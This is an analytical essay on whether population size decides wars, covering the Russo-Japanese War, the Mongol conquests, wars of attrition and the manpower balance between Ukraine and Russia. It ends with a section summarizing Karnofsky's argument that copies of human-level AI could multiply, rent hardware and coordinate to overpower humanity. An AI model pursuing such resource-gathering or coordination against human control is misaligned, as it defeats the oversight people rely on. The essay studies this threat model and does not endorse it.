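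Kuropatkin thought Russia had made peace just as it was about to win. It had a million men in the Far East, including more than 300,000 young soldiers who had seen no fighting, and the railway was carrying four times as many military trains as at the start of the war. Evidence of what other generals thought is poor. In June 1905, the Opunake Times' *The War* (1905) carried a report that Kuropatkin's successor, Linevich, and other generals had not sent a joint message about continuing the war, and that the message was fabricated. Three weeks later, another press report, *Russo-Jap War*, said that Linevich and other generals had asked the tsar for six more months. Both reports cited correspondents of the same London newspaper.

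Kuropatkin's own reasoning casts doubt on whether Russia could have won by fighting on. Before the war, he judged that Russia would need twice as many troops as Japan to attack, and he wrote afterwards that events had proved him right. Even in the summer of 1905, Russia had only about one and a half times as many. It had also lost the ships it needed to cut Japan's supply route. Russia could probably have held its line in Manchuria longer than Japan could afford to keep an army there, and so got better peace terms, but driving the Japanese out of Port Arthur and Korea would have been much harder.

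### The war as a case against power transition theory

Steinback and Childs use the war to criticize power transition theory, which expects a dissatisfied country to challenge a stronger one when it has nearly caught up. Japan attacked with less than half of Russia's strength, measured by either CINC or GDP, and won. They say Russia lost because it couldn't get its forces to the theatre, its tactics were out of date, and its soldiers had little wish to fight.

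Tactics help explain Japan's victory, because Russia's army started the war with better equipment. It had newer field guns and began issuing machine guns first, although Japan had more machine guns by the Battle of Mukden. But Russian gunners set up in the open on hilltops, while the Japanese hid their guns behind hills and used telephones to direct fire at targets the crews couldn't see. Russian infantry trained for massed volleys and bayonet charges, whereas the Japanese trained for individual marksmanship and night attacks.

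Steinback and Childs conclude that such theories can identify likely challengers, but that predicting a war requires studying the forces each side can bring to it. Their conclusion is persuasive, but they go too far in calling Russia's total power irrelevant. Japan's generals wanted to stop fighting in March 1905 largely because they knew how much of that power was still on its way.

### Distance, institutions and resolve

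Distance did the most to reduce Russia's advantage in numbers. Russia had three times Japan's population but only about 1.2 times as many troops at Mukden, the largest battle. To match them, the Japanese needed a modest advantage in skill, with each soldier about 1.2 times as effective as a Russian one, or 1.4 times under the square law. If Russia had been able to bring three times as many troops, each Japanese soldier would have had to be three to nine times as effective.

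Russia's distance from the fighting helped Japan only because Japan had a navy that could protect its transports and an army that could land quickly and replace its losses. Both came from institutions Japan had built since 1868. Russia's slow railway was partly a failure of its institutions, since it had pushed into Manchuria before it could supply a large army there. Distance also began to work against Japan as its armies moved inland, and it would do so on a much larger scale in China after 1937.

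Japan's institutions also had serious faults. Koda, in *The Russo-Japanese War*, credits the victory to good strategy, leadership and coordination, but *The Manchurian Campaign*, an unsigned article, describes an army full of favouritism. According to the article, Nogi got his command partly through regional connections and couldn't read a contour map. Both accounts can be true, because Japan only had to be better organized than Russia.

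Resolve is the hardest of the three to judge. Kuropatkin was struck by the patriotism of Japanese soldiers and the indifference of his own, but morale also depends on who is winning. Japanese discipline suffered too after the heavy losses of August 1904, and military police sometimes had to force men forward. Kuropatkin also describes a Russian "expert" on Japan whose estimates changed with the results. Before the war, the expert said that one Russian soldier was as good as three Japanese. After the first battles he decided they were equal, and a month later he wanted three Russians for every Japanese.

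The difference in resolve between the two sides explains the timing of the peace better than it explains the outcomes of the battles. Korea mattered far more to Japan than to most Russians, and by the summer of 1905 the tsar needed loyal troops more urgently at home.

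## How the Mongols conquered far more populous empires

Britain, the Dutch Republic and Japan had fewer people than their opponents but more output per head. The Mongols had fewer people and were also poorer than the empires they conquered. By 1206 Chinggis (or Genghis) Khan had united Mongolia's herding peoples by force. By 1279 he and his successors had conquered China, Central Asia, Persia and the principalities of Rus'.

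Nobody counted the Mongols in 1206, so historians estimate their population from the size of their army. In *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, Smith estimates that the army had about 105,000 men in 1211, which he takes to be every able-bodied male, and that the population was roughly 700,000. He says he counted the men as a fifth of the population, but that would give only 525,000 people. The blog post *The Mongol Military* lists estimates from 400,000 to 2.5 million.

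China was then divided between the Jin dynasty in the north, whose rulers were Jurchens from Manchuria, and the Song dynasty in the south. The Khwarazmian Empire covered much of Persia and Central Asia. The Jin population figure comes from Seshat, a historical database, and the other figures are commonly cited estimates. The last column is based on a Mongol population of 700,000 to 1 million.

| | Population | Army | People per Mongol |
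|---|---|---|---|
| Mongols | 0.7–1 million | 95,000–130,000 | 1 |
| Khwarazmian Empire | 5–20 million | 40,000–200,000 | 5–29 |
| Jin | 45–54 million | about 500,000 on paper | 45–77 |
| Song | 60–80 million | 400,000 or more | 60–114 |

The Jin had at least 45 times as many people as the Mongols but only about five times as many soldiers. The Khwarazmian ruler probably had fewer troops than the Mongols who invaded his empire.

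### Can a surplus explain it?

The Mongols lived mainly off their herds. They depended on settled peoples for grain and manufactured goods, including iron for weapons and stirrups, as W. W. Norton's *The Mongol Transformation of Afro-Eurasia* explains. The Song, by contrast, ruled what was probably the richest society in the world.

Beckley's formula fails badly here. If the Jin had 50 times as many people as the Mongols and the same output per head, their score would be 50 times as high. They were almost certainly richer per head, which would make the gap even larger. The Jin were also far ahead in total output and surplus domestic product. The formula was wrong about Russia and Japan too, but there it put the losing side ahead by only about two to one.

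A defender of the surplus view could reply that money poorly measures what a herding society can spare for war. Mongol soldiers brought their own horses and equipment, so the khan spent very little on his army, while the Jin had to feed and pay theirs. The Mongols may also have had unusually good grazing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Warm, Wet Times Spurred Medieval Mongol Rise* describes research linking their conquests to a boom in grassland.

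This reply has some merit, but it doesn't explain the timing. Steppe peoples had herded animals and shot from horseback for well over a thousand years without conquering all of China. Mongolia's wealth and population can't have changed much between 1180 and 1206, yet in that time its tribes went from raiding one another to threatening the Jin. The wettest years began around 1211, after Chinggis had united the tribes, so good grass may have helped sustain the conquests but can't have created the army that began them.

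### One army from many tribes

Herding let the Mongols mobilize a very large share of their population. World History Encyclopedia's *Mongol Warfare* reports that every male from 14 to 60 was liable to serve. But earlier chiefs could call on these men too, and had struggled to keep them together. A warrior's first loyalty was to his own clan, and he might go home once he had enough plunder.

Chinggis organized the army in units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. Decimal units were an old steppe practice, but he used them to break up the tribes that had fought him, scattering their men among units under commanders he had chosen. Tribes that had joined him willingly could often stay together. He also promoted commanders for merit, whereas earlier leaders had promoted them by clan seniority.

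The men in each Mongol unit had to answer for one another's conduct, according to De Re Militari's review of *The Mongol Art of War* by the historian Timothy May. Chinggis also shared out plunder only after the battle and punished anyone who stopped to take it earlier. Without that rule, riders who broke the enemy line could stop to loot the camp, giving the enemy time to regroup.

### How a smaller army could outnumber a larger one

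Mongol horses were small, and Smith says each soldier needed five so that he could ride a different one every day, which gave each horse four days' rest between rides. Only a picked force could have covered the distances of up to 100 miles a day that popular accounts credit to Mongol troops in Hungary in 1241, and not for long. An army travelling with its herds moved much more slowly.

Chinese armies had far more trouble with supplies than the Mongols did. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) cites the eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo, who calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry his food on an 18-day march and three on a 31-day march, because the porters had to eat too. An army of 30,000 would need 90,000 porters to march for a month, and it could go only half as far if it had to carry food for the return journey.

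An army that reached the steppe would find no cities to capture, and the herders could move their animals out of reach. Ko and colleagues quote the historian Owen Lattimore, who called this advantage an "indefinite margin of retreat". The Mongols could choose when to attack China, but a Chinese emperor couldn't easily attack them, however many soldiers he had.

The Mongols usually invaded in several columns behind a screen of scouts. May's *The Chinggis Exchange* explains that the generals agreed on meeting places and a timetable beforehand but otherwise acted independently. The enemy had to guard against every column, while the columns could join up for a battle.

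Lanchester's square law shows how much dividing an army could matter. Suppose a ruler has 200,000 soldiers in ten separate garrisons of 20,000, and 70,000 equally good invaders fight the garrisons one after another. The invaders win with about 30,000 men left, because 70,000² is greater than ten times 20,000². If all 200,000 defenders fought together, they would destroy the invaders and lose fewer than 13,000 men. The example leaves out city walls, which helped defenders a great deal, so the Mongols also needed ways to avoid long sieges.

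Muhammad II, the ruler of Khwarazm, divided his army in much this way when Chinggis attacked him in 1219. While one Mongol force besieged the border city of Otrar, Chinggis led another around the frontier defences and across a desert to Bukhara. By modern estimates, he had 30,000 to 50,000 men there against a garrison of 2,000 to 20,000. *The Shah and the Great Khan*, a thesis on the war, attributes Muhammad's defeat partly to the division of his army, but also to unreliable subordinate lords and to his mother, who held a good deal of power herself.

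In battle, the Mongols tried to make a larger army break its formation. Waves of riders shot their arrows and turned back before the enemy could reach them, and with fresh horses they could continue for hours. Sometimes they pretended to flee, so that the enemy's fastest horsemen would chase them and leave the rest of the army behind. At Mohi in Hungary in 1241, the Mongols surrounded a fortified camp but left a gap on purpose, then killed the Hungarians as they fled through it.

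Terror helped the Mongols take cities faster. They told cities to surrender or die, massacred many that resisted, and often let a few survivors escape to spread the news. Otrar held out for about five months. At that rate, capturing ten cities one at a time would have taken more than four years, but the people of Bukhara opened their gates within days. May argues that massacre was a calculated tactic and that several places submitted for each one the Mongols destroyed. But the Mongols didn't reliably spare those who surrendered. Much of Bukhara burned, and they drove captives ahead of them to the siege of Samarkand. Terror could also stiffen resistance, since people who expected to die anyway had little reason to surrender.

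### The Jin war and foreign manpower

The Jin had long kept the steppe tribes weak by setting them against each other. In one story, the Jin emperor told Chinggis that the Jin empire was like the sea and the Mongols were only a handful of sand. Chinggis invaded in 1211. The Onguts, who lived along the frontier, showed him a safe way in, and his army routed a large Jin force in the passes north-west of modern Beijing.

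The Mongols could now raid the countryside but still had trouble with walled cities. In 1214 the Jin bought peace and moved their court south to Kaifeng. Chinggis treated the move as a breach of faith, and in 1215 his troops took the old capital, Zhongdu, on the site of modern Beijing. The attackers included Khitans who had served in the Jin army until they mutinied. The Jin had overthrown the Khitans' own dynasty ninety years earlier.

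When Chinggis left to fight Khwarazm, he gave the Jin war to his general Muqali. Muqali had only a few tens of thousands of steppe cavalry and relied heavily on Khitan and Chinese troops. Local Chinese strongmen who joined him usually kept control of their districts and brought their own soldiers. The Jurchens made up only about a tenth of the Jin population, so many of the people they ruled had no strong reason to risk their lives for them. The Mongols destroyed the main Jin army in 1232 and finished the conquest in 1234.

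The Mongols lacked siege skills, so Chinese and Muslim engineers, some conscripted and some volunteers, built and operated most of their siege engines. The *Yuan shi*, the official history of the Mongol dynasty in China, records that by 1241 officials had enrolled about 105,000 soldiers from the households of north China. That was roughly as many men as Chinggis had commanded in 1211.

The Mongols needed clerks to make use of the rest of the population. Some courtiers reportedly wanted to clear north China of its farmers and turn it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser, persuaded Chinggis's son and successor Ögedei that the farmers would be worth far more as taxpayers.

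Under Möngke, who became Great Khan in 1251, officials took a census across the empire. Maiorov (2022), in *Rus' Lands in the Fiscal Policy of Möngke Khan*, dates it to 1252 in north China, 1254 in Iran and the Caucasus, and 1257 to 1259 in northern Rus'. Building on work by the historian Thomas Allsen, he argues that these counts were part of one programme to raise taxes, labour and recruits. Muslim administrators ran much of the programme, including Mahmud Yalavach in north China and his son Masud Beg in Central Asia.

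The system worked less well in practice. Maiorov finds that too few officials could apply Chinese methods elsewhere, so the Mongols soon turned to tax farmers, who bought the right to collect taxes and extracted more from the population. Even so, the Mongol state of the 1250s had much of the extraction capacity it had lacked in 1206, mostly because it had taken over other people's administrators and methods.

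Campbell, in *The Mongol Art of War*, another review of May's book, says the empire's forces peaked at more than a million men. This figure may be too high, because historians have often exaggerated the armies of great conquerors. If it is even roughly right, most of the soldiers can't have been Mongols, since there were only about a million Mongols of all ages.

### The Song war

The Song had helped the Mongols destroy the Jin by sending troops and grain to the last siege. They then tried to retake Kaifeng and other cities they had lost to the Jin a century earlier, and the Mongols drove them out. The war that followed lasted from 1235 to 1279.

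Horse archers were much less useful in the south, where rivers, rice paddies and walled cities slowed them. The Song also built fortresses on steep hills in Sichuan, and Möngke died in 1259 while besieging one of them. His brother Khubilai, who succeeded him after a civil war, ruled north China and could draw on its people and revenue.

The central battle of the war was the siege of Xiangyang, which began in 1268. The city guarded the Han River, the best route to the Yangtze. The Mongols couldn't starve it while Song boats could reach it, so Liu Zheng, a Song general who had changed sides, helped Khubilai build and train a river fleet. Muslim engineers from the west then built counterweight trebuchets, which used a falling box of rocks to throw stones. By May's figures, these could throw a 90-kilogram stone almost 300 metres, while the older type, which teams of men pulled with ropes, threw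 a 50-kilogram stone about 150 metres. Xiangyang surrendered in 1273.

Its commander, Lü Wenhuan, joined the Mongols and persuaded other Song officers along the Yangtze to do the same. The Song capital, Hangzhou, surrendered in 1276. Loyalists escaped by sea with two young princes, and in 1279 Khubilai's fleet destroyed theirs off the southern coast. Khubilai's admiral, Zhang Hongfan, was the son of a Chinese commander who had defected to the Mongols during their war against the Jin.

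Horse archers from the steppe could not have conquered the Song by themselves. By the 1270s the Mongols were using north China's soldiers and taxes, Persian siege technology and a navy with mostly Chinese crews. Even so, the Song held out for 44 years, about twice as long as the Jin and far longer than Khwarazm. Population and wealth therefore seem to have helped an empire resist for longer, even though they didn't save it.

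The Song war also fits the surplus view better than the earlier conquests do. Khubilai probably ruled fewer people than the Song did, but his territory was rich enough to pay for his fleet and sieges. The view fails mainly for the first stage, when a small, poor society with a very good army captured the resources that paid for the later wars.

### How much did divided enemies matter?

The Mongols were lucky that their opponents were divided. A Macmillan textbook says that China outnumbered them 100 to 1, which is about right for the Jin and Song populations together, but the two dynasties never combined their forces against the Mongols. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a scholar of Asia's great-power wars points out that the Song kept trying to recover lost territory even after decades of evidence of how dangerous the Mongols were. Rus' was also divided among rival princes, and Khwarazm had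 conquered much of its territory only recently.

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, whose work Ko and colleagues use, argued in *The Perilous Frontier* (1989) that steppe empires normally preferred extorting goods from a united China to governing it. On this view, the Mongol conquest was an exception. Later Chinese history offers some support. The Mongols often raided the Ming dynasty, which ruled a united China after 1368, and captured one of its emperors in 1449, but they never conquered it.

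Disunity among the Mongols' enemies was probably necessary for conquest on this scale, but it doesn't explain why the Mongols in particular benefited. China had been divided for most of the previous three centuries, and the steppe had been divided too. Each of the Mongols' main enemies in China, on its own, also had far more people than they did. The Mongols caused some of the disunity themselves by courting discontented minorities and rewarding officers who changed sides. Without Chinggis's reforms, the same divided enemies would probably have faced only the usual raids.

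### Where the Mongols failed

A Mongol army needed a great deal of grass. An army of 100,000 soldiers with five horses each had half a million horses to feed, which was hard to do for long in dry or wooded country. After taking much of Syria in 1260, Möngke's brother Hülegü withdrew most of his troops, partly because Möngke had died and partly because there was too little grazing. At Ain Jalut in Palestine, the Mamluks, soldiers of slave origin who ruled Egypt, defeated the small force he had left behind.

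The Mamluks also burned the grassland along the frontier to keep the Mongols from returning. May thinks the Mamluks were better soldiers man for man because they trained all their lives, though he adds that many of their battles with the Mongols were close. Many Mamluks were Kipchaks from the western steppe, whom slave traders had sold to Egypt after the Mongols conquered their homeland.

Historians disagree about why the Mongols left Central Europe in 1242. Two common explanations are Ögedei's death and a shortage of pasture. Pow (2012) rejects both and argues that the Mongols had too few men and too little siege equipment to take Europe's fortresses. If he is right, a small army's strategy of fighting in one place at a time works badly against an enemy with many strong castles, because each siege takes months and uses up men.

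Khubilai's expeditions against Japan, Vietnam and Java also failed. He invaded Japan in 1274 and 1281 with fleets from Korea and China. Between the two attacks the Japanese built walls along the coast and trained to fight in units, and a typhoon wrecked much of the second fleet. The Mongols invaded Vietnam three times between 1258 and 1288, and the defenders abandoned their capital and attacked the invaders' supplies. In 1293 a Javanese prince used a Mongol expedition to defeat his rival and then drove it out. Horses were of little use on ships or in wet forest, and many of the soldiers came from peoples the Mongols had only recently conquered.

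After 1260 the empire broke up into khanates that fought one another. The Mongols in Persia never brought their full strength against Egypt, because they also had to defend themselves against the Mongols of Central Asia and the western steppe. In China, floods, disease and quarrels among Mongol commanders weakened Khubilai's descendants, and Chinese rebels drove them back to the steppe in 1368.

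## Wars of attrition, where manpower told

The Song held out against the Mongols for 44 years partly because they could keep raising new armies. In a war of attrition, which one side loses by running out of men and materiel, this ability can matter more than winning battles. Such wars are the best evidence that population size decides wars, because in several of them the more populous side lost more soldiers than its enemy and still won. The table gives commonly cited figures, many of which historians dispute.

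| | Population | Men who served | Military deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, 1861–65 | 22 million | 2.1 million | 360,000 |
| Confederacy, 1861–65 | 9 million, 3.5 million of them enslaved | 0.8–1 million | 260,000 |
| France, 1914–18 | 40 million | 8 million | 1.4 million |
| United Kingdom, 1914–18 | 46 million | 6 million | 0.7 million |
| United States, 1917–18 | 103 million | over 4 million | 0.1 million |
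| Germany, 1914–18 | 67 million | 13 million | 2 million |
| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | 195 million | 34 million | 8.7 million or more |
| Germany, 1939–45 | 80 million | 17–18 million | 4–5 million |
| China, 1937–45 | about 500 million | 14 million drafted | 1.3 million to over 3 million |
| Japan, 1937–45 | 71 million | about 1 million in China at a time | 0.4–0.5 million in China |

### Peacetime armies and reserves

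The size of a country's peacetime army poorly predicts how it will do in a war of attrition. Ludvík's *The Poverty of Statistics* compares the armies each side had the year before nine wars between great powers since 1850. The side with the larger army won only four: the Austro-Prussian War, the two world wars and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan.

Counting peacetime soldiers before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 would have missed Prussia's trained reserves. In 1869, France had 474,000 soldiers and Prussia had 318,000. But Prussia conscripted nearly all its young men for three years, kept them in the reserve for four more and then moved them to a militia. In eighteen days, 1.18 million soldiers passed through German barracks, and 462,000 of them went to the French border. France relied on long-serving professionals and let rich men send substitutes, so it had few trained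 men to call back.

Ludvík concludes that peacetime numbers don't cause victory, on the grounds that a single clear counterexample disproves a causal link. That standard is too strict, because a larger army could improve a country's chances without guaranteeing that it wins. Nine wars is also a very small sample. The larger army did win the two longest and deadliest wars on the list, but even there the peacetime figures explain little. By those figures, the United States had 155,000 men before the First World War, and it went on to raise more than four million.

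### The American Civil War

In 1860 the US Army had about 16,000 men, so both sides had to build their armies almost from nothing. The Confederacy began conscription in 1862, a year before the Union did. It put about one in six of its free people into uniform, compared with about one in ten in the Union, partly because enslaved people did much of the farm work. For three years this effort and good generalship in Virginia made up for much of the gap in population.

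In May 1864 Ulysses Grant attacked Robert E. Lee in Virginia with about 120,000 men against 65,000. Over the next six weeks, Grant lost some 55,000 men and Lee about 33,000. Lee's army inflicted 1.7 casualties for each one it suffered, but it lost half its original strength, a slightly larger share than Grant's army did. Grant could replace most of his losses, but the Confederacy was already drafting men from 17 to 50. By the end of the year its rolls listed about 400,000 soldiers, fewer than half of them present.

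The Union also drew on its enemy's population. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in its army, most of them former slaves. The Confederate Congress didn't agree to recruit enslaved men until March 1865, less than a month before Lee surrendered.

### The Western Front

Germany and its allies usually inflicted more losses than they suffered in the First World War. About 5.4 million Allied soldiers died, compared with 4 million on the German side, but Germany's coalition had so many fewer people that this advantage wasn't enough. The German commander Erich von Falkenhayn later claimed that he had meant to wear down the French army at Verdun in 1916. France had about 380,000 casualties there and Germany nearly 340,000, which was a poor ratio for Germany because it was also fighting Britain and Russia.

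Russia's collapse allowed Germany to move about fifty divisions west, and in March 1918 it briefly had more troops there than the Allies. Its commanders attacked at once because they expected the Americans to arrive in strength by the summer. The offensives took a lot of ground, but by July Germany had lost around 700,000 men, possibly more. The high command then calculated that it needed 200,000 men a month to replace its losses. Recovered wounded could provide 70,000 to 80,000 a month, and the next class of eighteen-year-olds had only 300,000 men, or 25,000 a month over a year. Together they would have covered about half the need.

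By July 1918 about 300,000 Americans were landing in France every month, and 2 million had arrived by November. They were inexperienced, and French and British troops did most of the fighting in the final offensive. But every month that Germany held on would have made Germany's odds worse. Japan's generals had wanted peace in 1905 for much the same reason, even though they were winning their battles.

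### The German–Soviet war

The Union and the Western Allies were richer than their enemies as well as more populous, so wealth could explain their victories. It explains the Soviet victory much less well. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Soviet output in 1942 was only about two-thirds of Germany's, because the Germans had occupied land where some 40 percent of the Soviet population had lived. Beckley's formula would have strongly favoured Germany in a war between the two alone.

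The Soviet figures below come from the Russian general Grigori Krivosheev's study of military archives, and the German ones from the historian Rüdiger Overmans. The last German figure is a rough estimate of the eastern share of all German deaths in 1945.

| | Soviet soldiers killed, missing or captured | German soldiers who died on the eastern front | Soviet losses per German death |
|---|---|---|---|
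| 1941, from June | 3.14 million | 0.30 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 3.26 million | 0.51 million | 6.4 |
| 1943 | 2.31 million | 0.70 million | 3.3 |
| 1944 | 1.76 million | 1.23 million | 1.4 |
| 1945 | 0.80 million | 0.8 million | 1 |

The ratios are too high because the Soviet column includes prisoners who survived, while the German column leaves out both surviving prisoners and the losses of Germany's allies. This especially affects 1941, when most of the Soviet losses were prisoners. But the improvement is far too large to be explained by these differences in counting.

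In the first six months of the German invasion, the Soviet army suffered losses equal to more than half its original strength, but it still had about 4 million soldiers at the front in December. The Soviet Union had called up some 5 million reservists within days of the invasion. In August 1941 Franz Halder, the chief of the German general staff, wrote in his diary that his staff had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Germany had far fewer reserves. By the spring of 1942 its eastern army was about 625,000 men short, and it never made up the shortfall for long. In mid-1944 roughly 2.5 million Germans faced more than 6 million Soviet soldiers.

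Manpower gave the Soviet Union time, but the country didn't win the war at the loss ratios of 1941 and 1942. Its army learned to fight better, and its factories built more than twice as many tanks as Germany's in 1942, even though the Soviet economy was smaller. Even the Soviet Union came close to running out of men. By 1944 many of its infantry divisions had half their intended strength or less, and it was drafting men from the territory it had just retaken.

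### China against Japan

China had about seven times Japan's population when Japan launched a full invasion in 1937, but it lost most of the big battles. Japan took Beijing, Shanghai and the capital, Nanjing, that year, and Guangzhou and Wuhan in 1938. Chiang Kai-shek's government moved far inland to Chongqing and kept fighting, which the Qing emperor could have done in 1842 but didn't. In June 1938 Chinese troops breached the dikes of the Yellow River, causing a flood that delayed the Japanese and killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians.

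Japan kept around a million soldiers in China but could hold little more than the cities and railways. If 200 million people lived in the areas it had overrun, Japan had one soldier for every 200 of them. Yet it was still winning large battles there in 1944.

China had trouble turning its population into an army. By one widely cited estimate, 44 percent of the 1.67 million men it drafted in 1943 died or deserted before they reached their units. Those who arrived were often hungry and short of weapons. The Soviet Union and later the United States sent China aid, and those two countries did the most to force Japan to surrender. China's population and territory were enough to prevent conquest, but China probably couldn't have driven Japan out alone.

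### What made numbers enough

The side with more people can win a war of attrition only if the gap in skill is fairly small. The Qing could not have worn the British down by manning more coastal forts, because the forts' garrisons killed so few of the attackers. The Union could sustain losses of 1.7 men for each Confederate because it had more than twice as many men.

Recruits also need rifles and food, and a populous country may not have enough of either. In 1915 Russia sent some replacements to the front unarmed. The United States had men but few heavy weapons in 1918, so its troops relied mostly on French artillery. In the Second World War, the United States sent the Soviet Union about 400,000 trucks and jeeps and 4.5 million tons of food under the Lend-Lease aid programme. Spread over three years, that food would have given each of 12 million soldiers about a third of a kilogram a day.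 The Soviets received most of the aid after they had stopped the Germans outside Moscow, so it did more to help them advance than to help them survive.

A country must also survive long enough to use its population. The Soviet Union had room to retreat and moved more than 1,500 factories east, and the United States, protected by the Atlantic, had a year to train its army after it declared war in 1917. France had neither advantage in 1940. It had about 40 million people at home and more in its empire, but Germany defeated it in six weeks, before most of them could contribute to the war.

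Finally, people have to be willing to go on taking losses. In August 1864 the Union had far more soldiers than the Confederacy, but Abraham Lincoln expected to lose the presidential election to George McClellan, whose party wanted an armistice. The Union's capture of Atlanta the following month probably won him re-election. In 1917 mutinies spread through nearly half of France's divisions, and the army gave up large offensives for months. Russia's army collapsed that year while it still had millions of men.

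### Ukraine and Russia

Russia has about 144 million people and Ukraine an estimated 39 million. Yet Russia invaded in February 2022 with fewer than 200,000 soldiers. Ukraine started drafting men immediately and outnumbered the invaders by that summer. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in the autumn, and since then it has relied mainly on volunteers recruited with large payments.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) puts Russian casualties at about 1.4 million between the invasion and June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead, and Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. Russia's death toll is probably higher than this estimate of Russian dead. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) found at least 490,000 military deaths registered by the end of September in records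 that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency. Allowing for deaths not yet registered, it estimates about 700,000.

Ukraine's losses are also uncertain. In January CSIS estimated 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian deaths, but Meduza's *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) pointed out that volunteers had already listed 87,000 Ukrainian soldiers by name as killed and 85,900 more as missing. If most of the missing are dead, the estimate was too low.

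Russia roughly replaced its losses in 2025, with 406,000 recruits against 410,000 casualties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1406*. CSIS estimates that Russia lost 30,000 to 34,000 men a month in the first half of 2026 and recruited about 27,000. Walker (2026) reported in the Irish Examiner that Western officials gave a similar shortfall of 6,000 a month in August.

Ukraine's General Staff has since reported much higher Russian casualties. Its monthly count rose from 26,090 in February to 42,860 in July, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026), and had reached 54,400 by October, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Suffered Its Worst Month of the War* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures, and UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state outlet, so the rise is better evidence than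 the totals.

### When does the smaller side break even?

An army keeps its size when its recruits equal its casualties plus the soldiers it loses in other ways, mainly through desertion. Let E be the enemy's casualties per month, r the smaller side's recruits, d its desertions and other departures, and k the number of casualties it inflicts for each one it suffers. It breaks even when

E/k + d = r, or k = E ÷ (r − d)

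Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, said in August that the country must mobilize at least 30,000 people a month (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*). The table uses that figure and the middle of CSIS's range for Russian casualties. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian one during much of the war, and nearly eight in early 2026.

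| Per month | Russia | Ukraine, if the ratio is 2.5 to 1 | Ukraine, if the ratio is 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 27,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Casualties | 32,000 | 12,800 | 4,000 |
| Balance before desertion | −5,000 | +17,200 | +26,000 |

If nobody deserted, Ukraine would break even by inflicting 1.1 casualties for each one it suffered. With 10,000 desertions a month it would need to inflict 1.6, and with 20,000 it would need to inflict 3.2. Reducing desertions from 20,000 to 10,000 a month would therefore help Ukraine as much as doubling the number of casualties it inflicts for each one it suffers.

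According to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister said in March that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission, and that about 2 million men were evading service. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some deserters return after a rest, and argues that drafting more men without improving how the army trains and uses them could simply increase its losses.

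The 8-to-1 ratio is hard to reconcile with Budanov's figure, though. With only 4,000 casualties a month, Ukraine would need 30,000 recruits only if some 26,000 soldiers were leaving in other ways or it was trying to refill depleted units. Both may be partly true, but the ratio is probably also too favourable to Ukraine.

Russia's shortfall is less certain than it appears in the table, because many of the wounded return to duty. If 10,000 of the 32,000 come back, Russia's army is growing by 5,000 a month. Even if none do, a deficit of 5,000 a month is only 60,000 a year. Russia's armed forces have an authorized strength of 1.55 million service members, according to Meduza's *Putin orders fourth expansion of Russia’s armed forces this year* (2026). Another draft of 300,000 would cover the deficit for five years, or for only about eleven months if Russia lost as many men every month as Ukraine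 claims it lost in October.

Ukraine has nearly as many recruits as Russia, or more, because it conscripts people while Russia mostly pays volunteers. Vladimir Putin has reasons to avoid another unpopular draft, and he has dismissed rumours of one (Meduza, *Putin dismisses rumors of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’*, 2026). But The Insider's *Mobilization 2.0* (2026) describes Russian regions holding mobilization exercises and officials compiling an electronic register of people they could call up. Russia's population advantage is therefore still mostly unused, and Ukraine's position would get much worse if Russia called up more men and could train and equip them.

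### Drones and the need for infantry

Drones let armies hold a front with very few infantry. According to CSIS, movement is now difficult in a zone 20 to 40 kilometres deep, and by some estimates drones cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties. The newsletter Trench Art reports that the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman found as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometre in some sectors, where a battalion of several hundred would normally stand. These soldiers mainly spot targets for drones. At that density, 7,500 soldiers could line the entire 1,250-kilometre front.

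However, these thin lines partly reflect a shortage of soldiers. Some front-line units have as little as 30 percent of their intended strength, according to *The Ukrainian Mobilization Challenge*, a report from SCEEUS, a Stockholm research centre on Eastern Europe. New Eastern Europe (2026) describes isolated positions with a handful of soldiers each and wide gaps between them. Drones make it so dangerous to relieve these soldiers that some stay for months.

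Drones also need people. The American Prospect reports that operating each first-person-view drone effectively takes three or four trained soldiers, and that in some sectors more drone crew members die than infantry. Ukraine's armed forces have about a million members, but only a small fraction are at the front.

Attacking takes more soldiers than holding a line does. Russia needed nearly two years to advance the 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, mostly by sending small groups of infantry forward, with heavy losses. Ukraine retook some ground in 2026, but a deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk told the Associated Press that his unit barely had enough people to hold its own sector. In the same report, carried by ABC News, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute explains that commanders without reserves have to take troops from elsewhere on the front to exploit a success.

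## The argument that counts AI copies as a population

A country that loses 30,000 soldiers in a month needs about eighteen years to raise replacements from birth, while a company that has trained an AI model can start another copy with all the same skills as soon as it has a free computer. Several writers have concluded that enough copies could be at least as powerful as a country. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early and detailed case for this in his 2022 Cold Takes essay.

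### Karnofsky's premises

Most earlier arguments that AI could overpower humanity relied on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous too. His argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Such a system takes far more computing power to train than to run. The computing power that trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.
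3. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so there might soon be billions.
4. The copies coordinate with each other to overpower humanity.

He concludes that they could succeed without being any smarter than people.

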